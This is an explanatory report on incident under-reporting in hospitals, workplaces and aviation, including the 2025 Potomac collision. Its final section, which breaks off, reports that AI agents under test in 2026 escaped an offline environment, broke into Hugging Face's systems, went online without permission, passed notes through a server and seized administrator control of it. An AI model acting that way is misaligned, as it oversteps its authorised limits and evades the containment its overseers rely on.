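Hospitals' medical records provide an independent count of harm, which most of the aviation evidence lacks. The gap between that count and the number of incident reports is large, but it is much harder to tell how much of it comes from fear of blame.

### How much harm goes unreported

The best-known comparison is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). It began with a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the records for warning signs, such as a return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then read the 420 flagged cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed the patient.

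The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event, and received answers about 293 events. The systems had captured 40 of these, which gives a national estimate of 14 per cent. Staff were no more likely to report serious harm, and had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled someone. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

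Staff had reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. Fear of blame does not easily explain this difference, since a nurse can get into trouble over a fall too. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train their staff to report it, whereas a catheter infection develops over days and many staff regard it as a normal hazard of a hospital stay.

The hospitals' administrators gave similar explanations. They thought that staff had probably not seen 62 per cent of the events as reportable, for instance because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported. If staff had reported all of those, the systems would have captured 38 per cent of events. On this account, fear could explain at most a minority of the missing reports. But administrators are poorly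 placed to know whether staff are afraid of them, and the inspector general did not ask the staff.

The doctors also counted complications that nobody could have prevented, so the 86 per cent that went unreported is not a measure of hidden mistakes. Some hospitals may have lost or withheld reports in the two years before the inspector general asked for them, which would make the true share reported higher than 14 per cent. The review covered only harm, not near misses. Near misses often leave no trace in a patient's notes, so staff may report an even smaller share of them.

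Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, report that American estimates of the share of incidents that go unreported range from 50 to 96 per cent. Much of that variation is probably due to differences in what researchers counted as an incident.

The inspector general repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals gave information about 266 harm events. The hospitals had failed to capture 49 per cent of these events, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured another 16 per cent.

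Hospitals had definitely captured 94 of the 266 events, or 35 per cent, compared with 14 per cent ten years earlier. TechTarget reports the improvement as a fall from 86 to 49 per cent in events not captured, which exaggerates it by leaving out the unclear cases. The later study also counted events that other surveillance systems had picked up, so part of the rise may be unrelated to staff's willingness to report. The HHS inspector general's own summary, *Adverse Events*, calls the results similar to those of more than a decade ago.

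Definitions were again the main problem. Staff did not regard 46 per cent of the missed events as harm. Another 20 per cent were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, and several hospitals required reports only of serious injury or death.

Hospitals themselves may also fail to report events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. A nurse who overcomes the fear of reporting an event to a manager has no control over whether the hospital reports it externally.

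### Edmondson's eight hospital units

The most influential evidence that blame hides errors comes from a study of drug errors in hospital units. Amy Edmondson of Harvard expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found more in the better-led units.

The study covered eight units, chosen at random from two city teaching hospitals. Trained investigators, working independently of Edmondson, spent six months counting drug errors that had harmed a patient or could have. They read the charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days across the units. 159 of the 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists who received a questionnaire about their unit returned it.

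The table shows the correlation between each rating and the rate of detected errors. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the eight units in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

| How staff rated their unit | Correlation with detected errors | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse manager coaches staff well | 0.74 | Yes |
| Nurse manager sets clear direction | 0.74 | Yes |
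| Unit performs well | 0.76 | Yes |
| Staff get on well | 0.74 | Yes |
| Staff are willing to report errors | 0.55 | No |
| Mistakes are not held against people | 0.44 | No |

Edmondson concluded that the well-led units were not necessarily making more mistakes. The investigators could count only the errors they detected, and they detected more where staff were willing to talk. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, observed and interviewed staff in all eight units and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the detected error rates, except in one unit.

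The interviews suggest how the units differed. The nurse manager of the most open unit thought a non-punitive environment was essential. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient felt that the manager had put her "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits. These wards were in the same hospital, so the differences came more from particular managers and doctors than from the hospital's decisions.

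Two further results support Edmondson's reading. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching, while errors that chart review had also found correlated at only 0.31, as one would expect if leadership affected reporting more than it affected errors. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to leadership. If the well-led units had treated sicker patients with more drugs, they would probably have had more of these reactions too.

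But with only eight units, a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true one anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.95. The difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The question most directly about blame, which asked whether the unit held mistakes against people, had the weakest correlation in the table. The causation could also run the other way, since a team that already talks about its mistakes may rate its manager more highly for it.

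The study therefore supports the claim that a high count of detected errors sometimes comes from a well-run ward. A manager who ranked these eight units by their error counts could have punished the best-led ones. The study cannot show how many errors blame conceals or whether open units make fewer errors, because, as Edmondson accepts, the data could not separate actual errors from detected ones.

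### Injuries missing from company records

Some workplaces have a second count of injuries that can be compared with the reported one. Tahira Probst, an American psychologist who studies workplace safety, and her co-authors Brubaker and Barsotti made this comparison in a 2008 study of 38 contractors at a large construction site in the north-western United States. They compared medical claims for injured workers, held by the site's insurance scheme, with the injury logs that each company had to keep for the federal safety regulator. They also surveyed 1,390 employees about their company's safety climate, meaning how seriously it appeared to take safety.

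Companies with a poor safety climate left out 81 per cent of the injuries that belonged in the logs, compared with 47 per cent at companies with a good climate. If the climate caused the whole difference, improving it from poor to good would raise the share of injuries recorded from 19 to 53 per cent, but almost half would still be missing.

This is better evidence than Edmondson's that a low count can be misleading, because the claims provide a figure that doesn't come from the company's log. It is weaker evidence that fear keeps workers quiet, because those whose injuries led to medical claims had already seen a doctor about them. Somebody at the company then failed to log the injuries, perhaps to keep its official injury rate low. The difference between companies may therefore reflect how honestly they kept records more than how afraid their workers were.

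Probst and Estrada (2010) asked 425 employees in five hazardous industries how many accidents they had had and how many they had reported. Under-reporting was worse where employees thought the safety climate was poor or that supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. However, the same people supplied the accident counts and the workplace ratings, and someone who resents an employer may remember more of its failings.

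### What staff say stops them

Surveys of hospital staff differ on how much fear discourages incident reporting. Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, gave 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals a list of 19 possible reasons for not reporting. Lack of feedback came first for both groups. Worry about disciplinary action came 18th for doctors and 14th for nurses.

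Some later surveys used similar lists. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* covers about 5,800 junior doctors, and *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* covers 211 people who treat cancer patients.

| Who answered | No feedback | Reporting takes too long | Fear of discipline or punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
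| Doctors, South Australia | 58% | 54% | 8% |
| Nurses, South Australia | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Junior doctors, Japan | 10% | 45% | 6% |
| Cancer care staff | 34% | 34% | 49% |

The cancer staff worried even more about legal action (59 per cent) and getting into trouble generally (61 per cent). Fear was also the top barrier in *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, a survey of 308 nurses in Jordan. The main obstacles there were discipline, blame and forgetting to report. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* covers an Iranian survey in which about half of 251 critical care nurses had made an error and 71 per cent had not reported it. Those nurses feared blame, demotion and financial penalties.

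The disagreement may partly reflect differences in what happens to people who report. The South Australian system gave reporters legal immunity, so staff there had less reason to be afraid. They may have ranked fear low because that protection was working, and their ranking doesn't show that fear would be unimportant in a hospital without it.

Many of the Australian doctors had also not got far enough in the reporting process to worry about the consequences. Only 43 per cent knew how to find the reporting form, and more than 40 per cent of the senior doctors had never completed one. In the Japanese survey, junior doctors' complaints differed according to whether they had reported before. Of those who had never filed a report, 39 per cent did not know the criteria for reporting and 7 per cent complained of a lack of feedback. Of those who had filed one, 25 per cent were unsure of the criteria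 and 13 per cent complained about feedback. An organisation that makes its criteria clearer can therefore expect more complaints about feedback.

People may also be reluctant to admit to fear, even in an anonymous survey, as Evans and colleagues point out. About half of the doctors chose "the incident was too trivial", which is a more comfortable answer than "I was afraid". More of the Australian staff agreed with statements that expressed anxiety indirectly. Nearly a third of the doctors agreed that junior staff often get unfair blame for incidents, and a third of the nurses wondered who else would see what they disclosed.

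The broadest ranking puts fear first. Archer and colleagues reviewed 110 articles with over 29,000 participants and counted 748 mentions of obstacles to reporting:

- Fear of adverse consequences accounted for 161 mentions, or 22 per cent. Within this group, fear of litigation came up 30 times and fear of blame 24 times.
- The reporting process accounted for 110, or 15 per cent, mainly because it took too long or was too complicated.
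- Characteristics of the incident, such as how much harm it did, accounted for 92, or 12 per cent.

This ranking counts how often researchers mentioned each obstacle, so it is weak evidence of how many reports each one prevents. The review counted an obstacle again each time an article repeated it. The Australian questionnaire had separate statements about litigation, discipline, getting into trouble, being tracked down and having the case discussed in meetings, but only one about feedback. A survey like that could add five mentions of fear and one of feedback, even though feedback was the most common complaint. The reviewers also did not give better studies more weight.

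Fear is still more than a minor concern. It appears even in surveys about reporting the side effects of medicines, where the person reporting has often done nothing wrong. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* found that lack of knowledge and training was the most consistent obstacle, but that fear of blame and legal consequences was common in both rich and poor countries.

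Other beliefs can stop people reporting even when nobody threatens them. For *Beyond Blame*, Waring (2005) interviewed 28 specialist doctors in Britain, who said that blame put them off reporting. But they also saw errors as an inevitable part of medicine, which can make reporting seem of little use. In South Australia, 49 per cent of nurses saw no point in reporting a near miss, and only 42 per cent of all the staff thought they should always report a near miss with a drug. This is a serious obstacle to learning from near misses, and a promise of immunity would not remove it.

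Outside hospitals, the expectation that nothing will change can be as common as fear. E&E News' *Survey strips bare a fearful culture* describes a survey of US Department of the Interior employees who had experienced gender-based harassment or discrimination. Only a quarter had complained. Of the rest, 47 per cent thought nothing would come of a complaint and 42 per cent thought it would mark them as troublemakers. Harassment differs from a safety incident in many ways, particularly because the person complaining is the victim, but in the decision model both beliefs make silence more likely.

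### Culture scores and just culture programmes

Hospitals in many countries measure blame with a standard questionnaire from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ's *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* describes a version with 42 questions grouped into 12 scores, including one for "nonpunitive response to error" and one for feedback and communication about errors. Staff also say how many events they have reported in the past 12 months.

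Blame had a surprisingly weak link with how often staff reported events in *Patient safety culture in Peking University Cancer Hospital in China*, a survey of 1,562 staff. The score for reporting frequency had a correlation of 0.41 with feedback but only 0.17 with a non-punitive response. Squaring these correlations shows that feedback can statistically account for about 17 per cent of the variation in reporting scores, and a non-punitive response for about 3 per cent. Both figures may overstate the causal effect, because staff who are generally happy with their hospital tend to rate everything highly.

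*Patient safety culture in a large teaching hospital in Riyadh* found that staff who gave higher marks for non-punitive response had reported fewer events. The more likely explanation is that people learn how their hospital treats reporters by reporting something, not that a less punitive response reduces reporting. Staff who have never filed a report can easily believe that the hospital would respond well, while frequent reporters may have seen otherwise. Staff with more events to report may also work in more dangerous and stressful departments.

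*An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) compared hospitals that had adopted just culture with those that had not. According to Physician's Weekly (2018), 211 of 270 American hospitals said they had adopted it. Edwards found that adoption had not improved non-punitive response to error and was not associated with the hospitals' public quality ratings, and concluded that just culture was not enough to create a hospital free of blame.

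This result should worry hospitals that have bought training and rewritten their policies, but it does not show that a fair response to error is useless. Edwards relied on an informant at each hospital to say whether it had adopted just culture, and a hospital can adopt the term without changing how its managers behave. Only 59 hospitals were left for comparison. Some of the others may have adopted just culture because of a bad record, which would hide a benefit. A hospital's quality rating also depends on many things besides whether its nurses report errors.

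The 33 hospitals whose informants thought just culture had made a strongly positive difference had a somewhat better process for reviewing doctors' work. That could mean just culture helps when a hospital applies it properly, or only that enthusiastic informants work at better-run hospitals.

If Edmondson was right that the climate differs from ward to ward, a hospital-wide policy may not change how ward managers respond to mistakes. A nurse who has just made a mistake is probably thinking about what the ward manager will say, and the policy affects that conversation only if the manager follows it.

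### Attempts to raise reporting

A correlation cannot show what would happen if a hospital made reporting safer. The cleanest test would randomly vary the threat of blame and measure what people disclosed. Lawton and Parker (2002), in *Barriers to incident reporting in a healthcare system*, used a similar method to study a different question. They gave 315 doctors, nurses and midwives from three English health trusts nine short scenarios about a colleague who had followed a protocol, broken one, or improvised where none existed. The patient's outcome was good, poor or bad, depending on the version. The experiment could show whether a bad outcome made people more willing to report a colleague, but not whether a hospital's promise to treat the colleague leniently would.

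Studies that changed the reporting system are more practical, though few of them isolate the effect of blame. In *Voluntary medical incident reporting tool to improve physician reporting of medical errors*, Okafor, Doshi and Miller (2015) found that reports from doctors in an American emergency department rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012, after it introduced a web-based reporting tool. In the decision model, an easier form reduces the effort of reporting but not the penalty. The sevenfold rise is large, but the study had no comparison group, and other changes over the three years could have contributed to it.

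*The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game* describes an attempt to teach junior doctors at two hospitals about reporting. Reporting changed at one hospital but not significantly at the other, where 74 per cent of participants said they discussed their concerns informally. These doctors had noticed problems and were willing to talk about them, so fear of speaking at all did not keep the information out of the formal system.

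The best evidence comes from South Australia, where Evans and colleagues used their survey as the baseline for a controlled trial. The trial, which they published in 2007, compared ten hospital units that received a package of changes with ten that did not, over 40 weeks. The package addressed most of the obstacles that staff had named:

- A one-page form replaced a three-page one, and staff could also report to a nurse by telephone at any hour.
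- Reports went first to the hospital's patient safety manager, because some staff believed that ward managers used them against people. Staff could leave out their names.
- Manuals, posters and teaching sessions explained what to report.
- Newsletters and meetings told staff what had come of the reports.

On wards and in intensive care, the package brought 60 more reports per 10,000 days patients spent in a bed than in the control units (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 97). For a full 30-bed ward, that is slightly more than one extra report a week. Emergency departments gained about 40 reports per 10,000 patients who came in. Staff also reported a wider range of problems, so the share of reports that concerned falls dropped from 36 to 24 per cent even though the number of reported falls doubled.

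The gains did not extend to intensive care units or to reporting by doctors on the wards. Doctors filed only 5 per cent of all reports. The three units that held at least three feedback sessions received more reports from doctors than the other seven combined, which supports what the staff had said about feedback. But the sessions were harder to arrange where doctors were not interested, so interest in reporting may have led to the feedback rather than resulted from it.

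Reports from the medical and surgical control wards doubled during the trial, perhaps because staff moved between wards or because the state was also training people to investigate incidents. Without those wards for comparison, the researchers would have credited the package with a rise that was happening anyway. The emergency department's sevenfold increase may include a similar background rise. The researchers could not assign the city units at random, however, and units whose staff were already keener on reporting may have gained more from the package.

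The trial simultaneously reduced the effort and danger of reporting and raised its apparent benefit, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. Anonymous reports were more likely than signed ones to concern matters that might implicate a manager (18 per cent compared with 12 per cent), so some people were clearly using anonymity to protect themselves. But no more than about 15 per cent of the reports from the units that received the package were anonymous. Most of the people who reported were willing to give their names once the form was short and went to someone other than their own manager. The trial measured reports, not harm to patients, so it doesn't show whether the additional reports made anyone safer.

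## When reports do not lead to repair

A report improves safety only if someone acts on it. Pilots and controllers at Washington's Reagan National Airport reported near collisions between helicopters and airliners for years, and the controllers proposed a remedy. The FAA acted on the proposal only after a collision killed 67 people.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from the airport, killing everyone on both aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. The NTSB's full investigation report is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

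The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank, while the jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. A helicopter over the bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would be only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path, and closer if it strayed over the water. Controllers mostly relied on visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it. That night the helicopter's instructor pilot reported the jet in sight but was probably looking at a different aircraft. The controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but one of them pressed a radio switch for 0.8 seconds during the instruction, so they never heard it. Their altimeters were probably reading about 100 feet too low, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

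### Who held the near-miss data

Several organisations already had records of close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. The periods and definitions differ, so the rates below are only roughly comparable.

| Source | Who could see it | Encounters per year |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | The airlines and the FAA's data-sharing programme | 18 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | The FAA and the programme | 8 |
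| Controllers' voluntary reports | The FAA and the programme | 2 |
| NASA's database | Anyone | 1 |
| Army near-miss reports | The Army | 0 |
| Radar, less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | The FAA and the programme | 26 |
| Radar, less than a nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | The FAA and the programme | About 4,700 |

The last row comes from a count of 15,214 events between October 2021 and December 2024. The final report attributes this figure to radar, so it did not depend on anyone's willingness to report. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB's chair had said in March 2025 that it came from a voluntary reporting system. The count includes many encounters in which a helicopter pilot could see the aeroplane and was avoiding it properly, so not all of the events were near misses.

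Automatic records also had a gap. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens, and PSA required its pilots to report every such order. The system gives no orders below 900 feet on the way down, because it would produce too many false alarms there. Pilots therefore did not have to report a conflict on the last part of the approach, where the collision happened. The airport had 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which made it look safer than average.

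No organisation put the records together. PSA could not see the radar data. The Army did not take part in the data-sharing programme or monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, although about half of the helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at some point. The FAA had access to nearly everything, but its national analyses combined all the traffic at each airport and did not examine helicopters separately.

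FAA software also flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the agency's reviewers classed none of them as a near collision. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and a risky encounter under visual separation could be legal. According to Gizmodo, investigators told the board that reviewers had considered close calls case by case, which would make it easy to miss that so many had happened in the same few places.

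Most helicopter operators never learned that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. One operator that did find out changed its procedures.

### The controllers' warnings

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place. Controllers at the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. One member told the NTSB that the group had put the proposal to the tower's manager and that he knew of no formal response. Another recalled hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security". The group raised the idea again in later years, but investigators could not obtain any records of the requests or answers.

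In 2022 the group made a much smaller request, for the helicopter chart to mark three "hotspots" where pilots and controllers should take extra care. The aircraft later collided at one of them. The FAA's charting office received the request in 2023 and refused it, saying that hotspots concern movement on the ground and that the specification for these charts did not include them. The FAA did make the boundary changes in the same proposal, which were meant to reduce helicopter noise.

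The refusal may have been the correct decision about chart symbols, but nobody who handled the request had to decide whether the route was safe. FAA orders required an annual review of each helicopter chart. That review would have been an obvious time to consider the route's safety, but the agency could not produce a record of one for Washington. In March 2025, about six weeks after the crash, the FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from the chart.

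The controllers had identified the right place years before the accident, with a near collision and radar data to support them. Their proposal may have seemed less obvious then than it does in hindsight. The FAA presumably receives many suggestions for changing its airspace, and some of those it turns down would do no good. But it should have given the controllers a proper answer, even if it could not foresee the accident.

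The tower was also under pressure to handle more traffic. Controllers described a "make it work" attitude and often asked pilots to switch to runway 33 because aircraft were arriving too close together for runway 1. Their skill at coping probably made the underlying problem less visible to managers.

### Whether fear kept people quiet

Some staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared reprisal, but that does not explain why the route stayed where it was. Some agreed to speak to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. A former quality control specialist at the tower said managers often discouraged reports of aircraft getting too close because such reports made the tower "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for repeatedly raising safety problems. If she is right, the compulsory reports understate what happened. However, controllers told investigators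 they were comfortable reporting, and they filed about 40 voluntary reports a year on all subjects. The working group had also made its proposals openly.

The Army had nearly the reverse problem. The NTSB found that the climate in the helicopter units was generally non-punitive and that people felt able to raise concerns with their superiors. Yet the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash.

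The pilots gave no reason for this, and the NTSB recommended that the Army survey them. In the decision model, a non-punitive climate lowers the expected penalty for reporting, R, but the pilot still has to think a report is worth the effort. The brigade had only one full-time safety manager until shortly before the accident, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. A pilot might reasonably have doubted that anyone would study a report. Many pilots may also not have known they had anything to report, because their altimeters read low and nobody told them about the warnings in the airliners.

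### What voluntary reports can tell an analyst

Voluntary reports are good evidence that a hazard exists, and often of its cause. In April 2024 an airline captain told NASA about a collision warning on the approach to runway 19 at the same airport. The display showed a helicopter about 300 feet below and slowly climbing, and the controllers had not mentioned it. The captain suggested timing approaches so that airliners and helicopters would not cross at the same moment.

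The NTSB read 13 such reports from 2010 to 2024. Several problems came up more than once: helicopters flying too high, incomplete radio messages, confusion around runway 33, and one controller doing two jobs at once. Investigators found that all of these were also present in the collision. They already knew what had happened when they read the reports, which makes a match easier to find, but the descriptions are specific. Radar can show that a helicopter was too high, but a problem such as a controller struggling with two jobs comes to light only if somebody reports it.

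The same reports are a very poor guide to how often something happens. A search of NASA's database found 33 close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from 1988 to 2024, or about one a year, while airline pilots were filing 18 reports a year with their own employers. Several biases affect the NASA figure:

- NASA fully analyses only a minority of the events it hears about, so many reports never become searchable records.
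- Pilots who may have broken a rule have an extra reason to report, because they want the waiver. A pilot who merely saw a helicopter pass underneath does not.
- People can report only what they notice. The crew of a helicopter that sets off a warning in an airliner may have no idea that anything has happened.
- Interest in a hazard can change the number of reports about it. After a well-publicised crash, pilots may report encounters that they would previously have ignored.

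NASA tells users of its database to treat a count as the minimum number of events that occurred. An analyst who finds one report a year can conclude that the hazard is real, but not that it is rare, and should look for radar data to find out how common it is. To make such checks easier, the NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

### How a near miss can reassure

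Even people who know about a near miss may draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but gave significantly different ratings after a failure.

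In a second set of experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The distinction matters because someone who knows very little about a danger learns something from surviving it, so a lower estimate might have been reasonable.

How much people should learn from a near miss depends on what they record. Suppose a controller thinks a helicopter route is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe route has a close encounter on 1 flight in 1,000, and a dangerous route has one on 1 flight in 100. On either kind of route, 1 close encounter in 100 ends in a collision. On the next flight, two aircraft come very close but miss. Close encounters are ten times as common on a dangerous route, so a controller who records this one should now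 be about 91 per cent sure that the route is dangerous. A controller who records only that nobody collided will instead lower the chance of danger from 50 to 49.998 per cent.

Later work by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin describes two ways of seeing a near miss, as a disaster that almost happened or as a disaster that did not occur. People who see it the second way underestimate the danger and take more risks. Schneier (2015) reproduces the abstract in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

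Experiments with hypothetical managers may not reflect how experienced safety staff behave, so a study of real airlines is a useful check. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007, covering 64 airlines according to SL Enterprise. It in effect compared each airline with its own record at other times. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

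The study is observational and may have missed an effect. But its result fits the experiments, and it is a problem for reporting systems because an obvious near miss would probably attract attention anyway. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* quotes Dillon, by then Dillon-Merrill, on which events need more study: "It's the ones that don't scare you that we want the most attention on."

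A practical objection to this advice is that no airline could investigate every event that alarmed no one. SL Enterprise cites research that found crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of airline flights. Shawn Pruchnicki, a former pilot who teaches aviation safety, told a journalist that an aborted take-off may show a system coping well, and that more data is not always better. He is right that a good recovery can also teach something, but someone still has to work out whether the crew recovered through training or luck.

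Constant alarms make warnings easier to dismiss. In the half hour before the Washington collision, an alert about converging aircraft was audible in the background of 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions. Research cited by the NTSB puts nuisance alerts at 81 to 87 per cent of this system's total. A controller who has heard thousands of alerts and never seen a collision has good reason to expect that the next alert won't be followed by one either.

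Managers may be able to counter this. Design World describes a study, also involving Peter Madsen, of problems during uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise a near miss rather than pass it off as a success when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Other things at NASA may have changed at the same time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

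### Why hospitals struggle to learn from reports

Hospitals built large reporting systems on aviation's example, and critics think they copied the easy part. Charles Billings, who had helped to set up NASA's system, was one of the earliest critics. In a 1998 paper that Aerossurance quotes, he accepted that people in medicine under-report but doubted that this was the critical problem. In his view, hospitals already had many signs that things were going wrong but had not agreed on how strong a sign had to be before somebody acted.

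Kaveh Shojania, a Canadian doctor, similarly complained in *The frustrating case of incident-reporting systems* (2008) that hospitals had put a great deal of effort into gathering reports but had improved little as a result. Carl Macrae, who had studied airline safety investigators at work, developed the comparison with aviation in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), arguing that health care adopted the goal of collecting as many reports as possible but neglected the investigation that makes them useful. Airline investigators use rules of thumb, described in an LSE review of Macrae's earlier book, to interpret brief lapses and turn them into lessons, and a hospital does not acquire these skills by buying reporting software.

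Collecting everything can also make the analysis worse. Suzette Woodward, a British patient safety specialist, points out that a catch-all system produces so much data that any lessons come late and disappoint people, who then ignore them. England's National Reporting and Learning System, which began in 2003, was receiving about two million reports a year by the late 2010s. Spending 20 minutes on each would have required about 400 full-time staff.

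The critics could be too pessimistic. Writing a report may have made a nurse think about what went wrong, even if nobody read it, and a ward manager may have fixed the problem the same day. But neither benefit requires a national database. Under-reporting is still harmful even if the critics are right, because even an excellent investigator can't study an event that nobody mentions.

England has since replaced both its reporting system and its rules for investigation. The Learn from Patient Safety Events service took over from the old database, which closed in June 2024. The change to investigations is probably more important. A 2015 framework had required hospitals to investigate every incident classed as serious, normally within 60 working days. That encouraged them to finish investigations on time, whether or not they had anything new to learn.

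NHS England published the replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, in August 2022 and expected hospitals to adopt it by autumn 2023. It drops the general threshold of seriousness for investigating incidents. Hospitals must still investigate some events, including deaths that were probably due to problems in care, but otherwise they plan in advance which risks to study closely. A hospital can examine a revealing near miss in depth, or study twenty similar falls together without writing a separate report on each. This answers much of Macrae's criticism, but it also gives hospitals more freedom to avoid subjects that would embarrass them, so somebody outside the hospital needs to check how it chooses.

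It is hard to tell whether the reforms have made patients safer. The new reporting service uses different forms and definitions, so a change in the number of reports would show little. In July 2025 Penny Dash, a doctor and health service leader, concluded in a review for the government that considerable resources had gone into safety over the previous five to ten years for relatively small improvements. Her review covered safety work as a whole and did not isolate the effect of the new framework, which most hospitals had used for less than two years.

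Dash also recommended moving the national investigation body into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. This might make it easier to act on findings. But staff could doubt that what they tell an investigator will stay confidential, as American pilots did when their reports went directly to the FAA.

### Correcting the instance or removing the cause

An organisation can respond to a report by fixing the reported problem or by changing its cause. Managers at one railway in the federal close-call programme repaired the damaged switches that crews reported, but the repairs did not stop crews from damaging more, so the benefit lasted only as long as crews kept reporting.

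Suppose crews on a railway damage 100 switches a year and report 60. Repairing those leaves 40 that could derail a train. If the crews grow tired of reporting and report only 20, 80 are left. If the railway instead changes the signs and the layout so that crews damage only 10 switches a year, at most 10 are left, even if they report none.

The FAA came closer to removing a cause in the 1970s, when it changed its procedures at Las Vegas after NASA passed on two pilots' reports. Crews no longer had to notice that a clearance was too low and question the controller.

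Quickly repairing a fault and removing its cause affect later reports differently. A quick repair shows the reporter that speaking up works and encourages another report, which the organisation needs because the fault will recur. But someone who reports the same fault for the fifth time may decide that nobody is interested in fixing it properly. After an organisation removes a cause, reports about it should decrease. Reports can also fall because staff have lost trust, so managers need an independent count, such as a regular inspection of the switches, to tell which has happened. The organisation also has to tell staff what it changed, because they may not notice that a problem has gone.

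A cause removed in one place can remain in others. For example, a railway review team corrected outdated terminology only at its own terminal, leaving it in use elsewhere.

For years, controllers in Washington dealt with the conflict between Route 4 and runway 33 one flight at a time, by asking a helicopter pilot to wait, look out for an aeroplane or pass behind it. This worked until a crew missed the words "pass behind" on the radio. That stretch of the route is now gone, so controllers no longer have to resolve the conflict.

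## Missed warnings of model misbehaviour at AI developers in 2026

OpenAI's staff also handled a recurring hazard one event at a time in the summer of 2026, while they were testing how well new AI models could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. Staff had seen signs of model misbehaviour, meaning action by an AI model that its developer did not intend or authorise, at least three times in the previous seven weeks.

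The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The company was running the models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in a test environment that should have had no internet connection. The agents got out by exploiting software flaws, and entered Hugging Face's systems using other flaws and login details left exposed online.

### From late May to 21 July

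Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an internal software server as a message board, where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or describe what the team did next.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using a server as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before.

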